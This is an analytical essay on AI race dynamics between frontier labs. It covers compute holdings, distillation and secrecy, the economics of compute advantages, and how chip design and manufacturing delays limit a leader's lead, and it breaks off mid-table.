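Two models in Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how far followers can compensate for having less compute. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 150.0. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh as many. At the historical rate of about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, Kimi K2.5 should have scored about 16 points below GPT-5, but it scored less than two points below. Those extra 14 points correspond to getting about nine times as much out of each operation.

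Moonshot's own research over those months, distillation and better public methods could all have contributed to the gain. Tuning to benchmarks could have contributed too, which would make part of the gain illusory. The estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative. Still, a ninefold gain in under six months is far more than the usual pace of algorithmic progress would bring, so followers seem to get a great deal from the leaders.

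The leading US labs are much closer to one another. In the same data, from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that range is less than three months of progress, and the margins of error are wide enough that even the order is uncertain. These companies all have a lot of compute, so the gaps may be small because rivals with similar hardware stay close. They may also be small because methods spread quickly between the labs, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

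### Models and methods that stay inside

Public rankings cover only the models that labs let others test. Epoch AI warns that leading labs don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, so its figures may understate the lag. If a leader withholds a model for four months and a follower releases its own immediately, an apparent lag of four months is actually eight months.

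If a lab holds back a model, rivals can't distil it. If they don't know the model exists, they also don't learn that its capabilities are possible.

Anthropic seems to think that some of its information would be useful to rivals. It told METR that its redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders who judge the race by released models are therefore missing evidence that the company considers valuable. This doesn't show that Anthropic has a large hidden lead, because a company may prefer to keep even modest advantages secret.

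### Would automated research leak less?

As AI takes over more research, leading labs may find it easier to keep their methods secret. Today, many employees need to know how a lab trains its models, and any of them can take a job elsewhere. If AI systems did most of the research, a small group of people could supervise it, so fewer people could take the lab's methods to a competitor. The lab could also use its best model only for its own research and publish nothing about how it works.

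That secrecy would be expensive, since customers and investors pay for the lab's chips. A leader would probably compromise by selling a weaker version or releasing each model a few months late, and rivals could then distil whatever it released.

Automated research might also be easier to steal. Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, but AI researchers would leave code, instructions and records of their experiments on the lab's computers. A thief could take the whole method, along with the weights of the AI researcher that devised it. AI that hacks better could help the thief, but it could also help the lab find and fix its own security weaknesses.

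The other reply is that rivals will have their own AI researchers, who will rediscover the leader's ideas faster than people would. Kokotajlo supposed that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, but rediscovery is research, so it should speed up. AI researchers wouldn't shorten every part of the delay, however. Suppose a rival now needs five months to work out a method and three months to train a model with it. If AI makes the first part five times as fast, the total falls from eight months to four. For the total to fall much further, training runs would have to get shorter too.

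Rediscovery also takes compute, both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. If a discovery's benefit is visible only in very large training runs, a rival with few chips may be unable to confirm it, even if its AI researchers think of it quickly. Epoch AI adds that the labs with the most compute can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

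Followers therefore have to shorten their delay when progress speeds up, or they will fall further behind in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A lab that is always six months late would be 3 points behind at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. To stay only 3 points behind at the faster rate, it would have to cut its delay to about two and a half months, which is less than the three months that a single training run might take.

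## If compute is the limit, does the lab with the most compute pull ahead anyway?

If compute limits research, only labs with similar amounts of it will stay close. The five US developers with the most compute are within about a factor of three of one another, while the Chinese labs that publish their spending have less than a tenth as much compute as the leaders. A threefold advantage would give a lab a moderate lead. That lead would keep growing only if the lab used it to gain still more compute or more AI research labour.

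### Who has how much

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each lab was using in December 2025. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
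| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figures count all the chips a lab uses, whether it owns or rents them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same answer. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it is based mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

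OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve customers. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training. Half of OpenAI's total is about 870,000 H100 equivalents, which Anthropic could match by using 73 per cent of its smaller total. The two labs may therefore have had similar amounts of compute for research, even though OpenAI had almost 50 per cent more overall.

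Anthropic is also catching up in spending. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic's spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's memo predicted Anthropic would have only 3 to 4 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. But some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites give each company 5 to 6 gigawatts.

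Differences of this size seem to have a modest effect on models. In May 2026, the best public models from the top four companies ranked in the same order on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the companies had ranked by compute the previous December, though Anthropic had a stronger model that it had not released to the public. OpenAI had 1.75 times Meta's compute, which should give its model a lead of about 3.6 points if its training runs were also 1.75 times as large. The actual lead was three points, but the figures are too rough for such a close match to mean much. Labs can also waste compute. xAI carried out the largest training run known as of mid-2026, but Epoch AI thinks its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models are probably inefficient for their size.

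The assumption that labs have similar hardware does not hold for Chinese labs. The tenfold figure comes from the accounts of two start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, so it may overstate the gap for bigger companies such as Alibaba. US export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own AI chips are less advanced. Chinese labs can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and may widen as US companies build larger data centres. After that, the gap will depend on export policy and how quickly China's chip production improves.

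### What a threefold advantage buys

A lab with more compute can run more experiments at once, run larger ones, or run more copies of its AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

Take two labs with equally good research staff, one of which has three times as much compute for experiments. If progress rises with compute to the power of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, the larger lab's software progress is

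3^0.45 = 1.64 times as fast

If the smaller lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency every nine months, the larger lab doubles its own every five and a half. If neither copies the other, the larger lab's methods are 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's after one year and 3.3 times as efficient after two.

That calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which the larger lab runs into first. In the growth equation, steady research effort raises A^β at a steady rate. The larger lab's A^β rises 1.64 times as fast, so it approaches 1.64 times the smaller lab's. Its efficiency advantage therefore approaches 1.64^(1/β), which is 2.7 if β is 0.5 and 1.9 if β is 0.75. If both labs have the same amount of research labour, a constant advantage in compute leads to a limited advantage in algorithms.

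Once AI did the research, the larger lab could also run three times as many AI researchers, so the two labs' labour would no longer be equal. The larger lab's progress would then be 3^0.55 × 3^0.45, or three times as fast. Automation therefore makes a compute advantage more valuable. Labs are already moving towards automation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share must have started very small.

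The larger lab can also use its compute for a training run three times the size. At about 4.5 points per doubling, that adds about seven points to its score on the capabilities index, or about six months of progress at the recent pace. But if useful experiments have to be close in size to the final model, each one also needs three times as much compute. The lab then can't run more experiments than its rival, so it gets a better model but doesn't discover new methods any faster.

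### Methods that work better at large scale

The same method can also be worth more to a lab with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. They also tested later changes to the transformer by training a modern version and one with four of the changes since 2017 reversed, each at a range of small sizes. The modern version needed less compute, but its advantage hardly changed with size. Most improvements seem to work this way, helping large and small labs about equally.

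The large gains came from the improvements that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the early transformer gave a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data gave a factor of 3.7. All the improvements that don't depend on scale gave a combined factor of only 2.6.

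For very small models, the total gain was about 76-fold, including rough allowances for better data and better ways of splitting up text. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that is about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold at the 2023 scale. Cunningham and colleagues put the frontier rate at 2.5-fold a year. At rates of 1.5 and 2.1, five years of progress would give a developer of small models a gain of about 8-fold and a frontier lab a gain of about 41-fold.

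These rates don't translate directly into a gap between two labs today, because they measure progress against the LSTM. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency against an LSTM but nothing against an ordinary transformer, because the method stays the same while the models grow. A small lab that already uses transformers lacks only the compute to get their full benefit. The size of that benefit is uncertain, partly because better-tuned LSTMs might have done better.

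A lab that can't run large tests may also overlook new methods of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could make small models worse but large ones better, so such a lab would probably reject it. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that promising ideas "need to be de-risked at scale". If the richest labs keep the results of their large tests secret, they could be the only ones to benefit from such methods.

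### How much compute did past discoveries need?

Many important ideas took very little compute to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments that the original paper described. About half took no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they carried out the same calculations more efficiently, though some needed many chips at once.

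The transformer's inventors trained it on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-millionth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. So the method whose benefits grew most with scale already looked good in small tests.

Discoveries are taking more compute. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 operations and need about 1,000 H100s. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have enough for that. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

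That conclusion may be too strong, because the study leaves out a lot of compute, including failed experiments and most later tests at large scale. It also leaves out methods that closed labs have kept to themselves. The labs with the most compute are mostly closed, so the sample could easily miss discoveries that only they could have made. A small lab also needs a steady supply of discoveries to keep up, and the compute used in one successful experiment is a poor guide to how many failed ones came before it.

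A shortage of compute can have advantages. Epoch AI suggests that it pushes labs such as DeepSeek to try risky methods that could save a lot of compute. A frontier lab's training runs are much larger, so it has more to lose if an untested method fails and may prefer a familiar one.

### Does extra compute matter less and less?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a lead based on compute eventually shrinks, even if the leader's spending grows much faster than everyone else's. They use a scaling law in which a model's error in predicting text is

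error = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the minimum error. Tripling C cuts the error above that minimum by 16 per cent, so each tripling removes less error than the one before.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The equation gives the following gaps.

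| Years | Leader's spending compared with the other developer's | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |

The gap is largest after a little over three years, or after about ten years with an older scaling law. A lead that eventually disappears could therefore last long enough to matter.

The evidence from real models is mixed. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models that were cheap to run had narrowed the gap with the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They were unsure whether their argument applied to models that learn by trial and error or compete with one another.

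The result depends heavily on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by members of the same group, proves that developers' scores always converge if the measure has an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, and the weaker developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no limit, then under mild conditions their scores converge only if they rise extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C).

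In a simple model of long tasks, an AI system fails at each step with probability ε, and every step has to succeed. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. Two systems with error rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent can manage about 69 and 139 steps. If both cut their error rates tenfold, they can manage about 690 and 1,390. The gap between their success rates on a single step shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, while the gap in task length grows tenfold.

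Some AI research tasks, such as fixing a known bug, have a natural limit, since the program either works or it doesn't. Others, such as running a research project for months without help, have no obvious limit, so a compute advantage could keep mattering there. In direct competition, the result also depends on how good the opponent is. A cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, but it would still lose to a better program on a bigger computer. In a cyberattack, or a race to make a discovery first, a small advantage might be enough to win.

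The same distinction applies to export controls. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls only delay a rival's progress towards abilities that have an upper limit, but can preserve a gap in abilities that have none. Their model assumes that everyone shares hardware and algorithmic progress, so followers would catch up more slowly than the model predicts if the leader kept its best methods secret.

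### From revenue to more compute

A leader can also widen its compute advantage by spending its revenue on more chips, which train better models that earn more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can accelerate even if algorithms never improve. If spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue, the loop accelerates only if doubling training compute more than doubles revenue. On their figures, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise revenue by a little over 15 per cent.

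Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If models improved by the usual three or four points that quarter, that growth is far above the threshold. But some of it probably came from customers adopting tools that already existed, and Epoch AI thought revenue almost certainly couldn't keep growing at that rate. Labs also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so part of the loop depends on what investors expect rather than what customers pay.

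The lab that starts with the most compute doesn't necessarily gain the most from this loop. In April 2026, while Anthropic was gaining ground, OpenAI told investors that its early investment in compute gave it a key advantage (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's share of US business spending on AI had risen to 40 per cent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent. Anthropic won those customers with less compute than OpenAI, and the revenue helped it buy more compute.

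The chip supply also limits this loop. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, neither could increase its compute much faster than chip production grew without taking chips from the other.

### Shared suppliers and investors

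Rivals can borrow or raise money to keep up, and chip companies have good reason to help them. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, the chip designer AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts of its chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the company. Anthropic also arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027 through a partnership with the chip designer Broadcom and Google, even though Google is a competitor. Small labs may find it harder to raise this much, so access to capital probably does more to keep the top few labs close to one another than to help others catch up.

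Several companies that own chips also supply more than one lab.

| Owner of the chips | AI developers it has supplied or agreed to supply |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Google | Its own DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Oracle | OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| SpaceX | Its own xAI, Anthropic, Google |

A cloud company that serves several labs earns money whichever lab is ahead, and takes less risk than one that depends on a single customer. This makes it harder for one lab to buy most of the supply. Existing contracts also protect rivals for a while, although a leader with much higher revenue could outbid them when the contracts end.

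The arrangement lasts only as long as the owners prefer renting out their chips to using them. Google owned about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as OpenAI was using. About half of Google's chips served its cloud business, and others ran products such as recommendation systems. If Google decided that a lead in AI was worth more than the income from those uses, it could gradually move most of its chips to DeepMind. That would give DeepMind roughly the threefold advantage in the example above and take compute away from some of its rivals.

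## Can a leader escape through AI-designed chips if others make them?

A lab could gain a moderate advantage over its rivals by having its AI design better chips, but probably too late to matter in a rapid burst of software progress. Nearly all the leading labs depend on the same few factories, and it can take two years to go from a finished design to large numbers of working chips.

### The two hardware loops

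In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing methods, and the better chips run more AI. Davidson and colleagues include in this loop all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories and power plants this requires.

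Either loop could in principle accelerate. Forethought's figure for the historical returns to hardware research, about 7, is far above the threshold of 1. But the growth equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, and a new chip design can't help until a factory has made the chips.

### From a design to a working data centre

Engineers decide what a chip should do and describe its circuits in code. They verify the design by simulation, because a mistake found later could cause months of delay. They then work out where each part goes and send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Specialists make the masks, the patterned plates that machines use to print each layer of the circuit. The factory builds up the layers on a silicon wafer, and packaging joins the finished processor to its memory. Engineers test the first chips, correct any faults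 and order more, and data-centre staff install them.

| Step | Usual time | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 18–24 months | Much of the work |
| Masks | Several weeks | Speed up the calculations |
| Making the wafers | 3–5 months | Reduce faults, but the physical steps remain |
| Packaging and factory tests | About 6 weeks | Reduce faults |
| Testing first chips and writing their software | Months | Write most of the software |
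| Production in volume and installation | A year or more | Help with planning |
| A new factory, if existing ones are full | 3–5 years | Little without capable robots |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, gave the wafer and packaging times in 2021. The design time is for a custom chip, and Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure of one and a half to two years.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is on track to take more than three years from the start of design to the bulk of production. It runs trained models rather than training new ones. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design to mid-2024 and tape-out to November 2025. OpenAI had working chips about six months later. It plans to install the first ones by the end of 2026, but most production will come in late 2027.

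Going from the start of design to volume production therefore takes almost three and a half years, including about 16 months for design. If AI had done the design in one month, OpenAI would still have needed more than two years. Once AI has removed most of the design time, getting better at design saves very little more.

### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put the large blocks of memory on a chip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that AlphaChip learned by trial and error to produce, in under six hours, layouts at least as good as human experts'. Google has used it in designing several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

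Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed the comparison in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the method and found that older techniques and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that they had left out the training on other chips that its own team did first, and had used far less compute. Google's use of AlphaChip in production shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have produced worse ones. Outsiders can't repeat the test on Google's designs, which are private.

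AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, has a language model propose changes to code and keeps those that score best on automatic tests. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but a standard tool used at a later stage of the design process independently found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the kernels used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent.

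Companies made larger claims in 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its own models had sped up parts of the work. Shan and colleagues report 16 months, but they count from hiring the team, which may explain the difference. It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's partner Broadcom saves time by reusing circuits from its earlier chips, and Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending and a very strong team.

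OpenAI did give figures for two parts of the chip. AI helped it cut the area of the matrix engine, which does most of a model's arithmetic, by 10 per cent and the area of another arithmetic unit by 8 per cent. The savings are useful, but a rival could match them by buying slightly more silicon.

A more radical design appeared in November. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a general-purpose processor that reached 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional one. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. All the results come from tests before manufacture, and the processor was not compared with the chips that labs use for AI. This is evidence that AI can explore unusual designs, but it doesn't yet show that a lab could use one to overtake Nvidia.

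Chip design suits AI because software can check many results automatically, but the best training data are hard to get. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of the industry, reports that AI is cutting the usual design time to less than a year, but that most real designs stay inside chip companies, which may refuse to share them with a start-up that wants to sell its own chips. One such start-up is Ricursive, which AlphaChip's creators founded and investors have valued at $4 billion. A leading AI lab could face the same problem, since it may have the best general model but lack the records of failed designs that Nvidia or Broadcom has built up over decades.

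### Faster code and new silicon

A lab can use AI to write faster code for the chips it already has. It can run the new code on every chip of that type as soon as the code passes its tests, without showing it to a supplier. Jalapeño's engineers more than doubled the chip's output at some settings in under two weeks without changing the hardware. But they started with immature software, and such gains run out as code approaches a chip's full capacity.

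New chips raise that capacity only as the lab installs them. OpenAI's next goal for its Jalapeño chip is 100 megawatts, about 2 per cent of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that some forecasters expect the company to have at the end of 2026. If the chip did twice as much work per watt as those it replaced, OpenAI's total capacity would rise by about 2 per cent. Code that doubled the speed of every existing chip would raise it by 100 per cent.

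Advances in coding AI and chip design can also reinforce each other. Jalapeño leaves out some features that make a chip's behaviour easy to predict, so getting the most out of it requires difficult, specialised code. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI accepted this because its coding AI, Codex, could do the tedious work. A lab with much better coding AI might therefore be able to use chip designs that would be impractical for others. It could also move its models more easily between companies' chips and so depend less on any one designer.

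It is harder to tell how much better Jalapeño is than the chips rivals can buy. Shan and colleagues found that it produced more text per megawatt than Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, and about as much per dollar. Vera Rubin used a technique that can cut the cost of text three- to fivefold, and Jalapeño did not. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. The tests were also easier than agents' long tasks. Vera Rubin was starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only samples of its own chip.

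Rivals that don't design their own chips can still buy better hardware from Nvidia. According to Shan and colleagues' analysis of Nvidia's claims, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its earlier GB200. A lab would gain a lasting advantage only if its own chips kept improving faster than the ones Nvidia sells to everyone.

### Shared factories and tools

A lab can design every detail of its own chip and still need the same suppliers as its competitors. TSMC makes both Jalapeño (Fortune, 2026) and the main processor of Vera Rubin, using the same 3-nanometre generation of technology. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

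Those suppliers had little spare capacity in 2026. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two most advanced chipmaking processes and its advanced packaging, called CoWoS, were all in short supply. Nvidia and Apple took most of the capacity, though Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more. Packaging may be easier to expand than wafer production. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that outside packaging firms were already adding capacity, but the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

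Factories take much longer. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new one takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". TSMC now has nearly 25 building projects under way worldwide, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of its October earnings call. It has moved the start of production at its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027, but it had already promised the second half of that year in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Urgent demand and record spending therefore seem to have brought production forward by months at most.

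Suppose a lab invents a chip that does twice as much work per wafer. It can't get a million of them next month, because other companies have already booked the factories. A lab that has always bought Nvidia's chips may have no bookings of its own, since Nvidia holds them. The better design would still help with any capacity the lab could get. If it received a tenth of the world's advanced wafers, it would have about 18 per cent of the new computing power instead of 10 per cent.

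Suppliers also spread improvements among their customers. If a lab's AI found a way to reduce faults at TSMC, TSMC would have to test and install it, and would normally want to use it on every production line. The lab could ask for priority in return, but TSMC has little need to agree while it can sell everything it makes. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power. TSMC said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". That is its own account, but TSMC, like the cloud companies, has good reason to avoid depending on one customer.

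Design tools spread in the same way. OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, are building a model to operate Synopsys's tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Synopsys also plans to put a separate set of seven design agents on general sale by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Its two main competitors, Cadence and Siemens, offer agents as well. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that their claims of autonomy vary and that all the agents remain subordinate to older tools. OpenAI could keep a stronger model for itself, but its rivals will still have AI agents to help them design chips.

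### Ways round shared production

The leader's most practical option is to design chips only for its own use. Google has used its own TPUs for about a decade, and doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. A lab that keeps its chips in its own data centres can also hide how they work. So far, though, Google has rented TPUs to competing labs, and OpenAI has presented the design of its Jalapeño chip at Hot Chips, an industry conference. Either company could share less if it thought its hardware gave it a decisive advantage.

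Booking production early would give a lab more control over supply. TSMC's customers now start working with it at least two to three years in advance, according to SemiWiki. Chen (2026), in *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*, adds that TSMC also plans its capacity with its customers' customers, which can include AI labs that buy chips through a designer. A lab confident that it was about to pull ahead could book far more than it needed. If it did pull ahead, rivals would find the factories full, but if it didn't, it would owe billions of dollars for chips it couldn't use. A lab whose breakthrough came as a surprise would have to buy capacity from companies that already held it, or outbid them for finished chips.

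A lab could also try to own a factory. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, is planning one called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but insists on running any shared factory. Musk's companies have plenty of money, but Wei argues that money isn't the main obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware, he says chip designers need two to three years to learn to design for a new manufacturing process, and another one to two to reach high-volume production.

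Very capable AI might shorten that learning by examining every faulty wafer and suggesting what went wrong, but it would still have to wait for the factory to make the wafers. Much of what TSMC knows comes from production records that a newcomer doesn't have, and stealing those records might help a new factory more than a better AI would.

Governments have the most power to change who gets chips. A government could go beyond export controls and order the factories on its territory to serve one lab first, or take over both the lab and the factories. Its power would depend on where the factories are. TSMC plans to build 13 factories for chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, so an order that covered only Arizona would affect a small part of the supply.

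State control usually helps all of a country's labs. It would let a single lab escape its domestic rivals only if the government chose to favour it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to make such concentrations of power harder. However, each extra country with an essential factory can block supplies to the others.

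### How far chips can improve, and how quickly

Forethought measures the remaining room for improving chips in operations per joule. This is a sensible measure for labs whose growth is limited by electricity, though a more efficient chip can cost more to make. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that present chip technology could become about 200 times as efficient.

They base a more distant limit on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. One joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and they allow a little more for intermediate steps, making about 10. The limit is then

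3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

Chips in early 2025 reached about 10^13, so they could become about three million times as efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might raise efficiency further, but nobody knows how to build a practical AI chip that way.

Production could grow more than that. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They thought this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much computing with equally efficient chips. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would raise that by another factor of a billion.

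| Loop | Time for one cycle | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Minutes for some code, about three months for a large training run | 6–16 |
| Chip technology | Two to three years at present, perhaps one with AI design | About 2 with present technology, 6 to Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | 3–5 years for a new factory | About 5 on Earth, 14 with solar power from space |

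The software range is Forethought's later estimate. The two hardware figures come from a rough note in which Davidson and colleagues estimate how much room for improvement physics leaves, setting aside human constraints such as regulation. Neither hardware estimate covers how soon anyone could reach those limits. A 200-fold gain requires between seven and eight doublings. If each new generation of chips doubled efficiency and took two years, that gain would take about 15 years. If AI cut the cycle to one year, it would still take almost eight.

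Manufacturing itself has improved more slowly. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and plans to start the next, A14, in 2028. At the same speed, A14 will use 25 to 30 per cent less power, so it will do at most about 1.4 times as much work per watt. Nvidia's much larger gains come mostly from better chip and system design, which is also where AI can help soonest. New machines are slow to reach production even once they exist. TSMC doesn't plan to use ASML's latest printing technology, High-NA, until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough.

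The delay matters most if software progress accelerates. About two years pass between Jalapeño's tape-out and the bulk of its production. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it rises about sixfold in that time. A chip that doubles a lab's capacity is still worth having in that case. If software progress ran ten times as fast, efficiency would rise a hundred-million-fold before most of the chips arrived, assuming that much improvement were still possible. By then, the lab's position would depend almost entirely on its algorithms, and the chip might not suit its new models.

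Hardware would matter more if software slowed down, because rivals could learn the algorithms they lacked while the leader kept improving its chips. A hardware advantage takes years to build, but rivals can't copy it by reading a paper or querying a model. If robots eventually did most of the work of building factories and power plants, their owner could use them to build more robots and chips. A lab would need land, materials, electricity and a lot of political permission to begin, and its rivals would probably notice the construction long before the factories produced any chips.

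## How far ahead would a leader get under each assumption?

Suppose two labs have equal hardware and equally good staff, but one is six months behind the other. Both double their algorithmic efficiency every six months, so the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the follower's. The assumptions determine how that lead changes once AI takes over the research. The arithmetic below is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows the true values.

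### A six-month lead in three cases

In the compute-bound case, automation triples the pace of research once, and a shortage of compute prevents any further acceleration. In the six months after the leader automates, it makes 18 months of progress at the old pace, while the follower makes six months' worth. The leader's capability lead therefore grows from six months of old-pace progress to 18, or three doublings. The follower then automates too, and the gap stops growing. The follower still needs only six months to cover it, because it now moves three times as fast.

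In the other two cases, AI researchers do all the work, and their number grows as efficiency rises. With λ at 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 11 per cent more if r is 0.8.

| Capability lead | After 6 months | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound, pace triples once | 3 doublings (8 times as efficient) | 3 (8 times) | 3 (8 times) |
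| Accelerating, r = 1.2 | 1 (2 times) | 2.7 (6 times) | 10.5 (about 1,500 times) |
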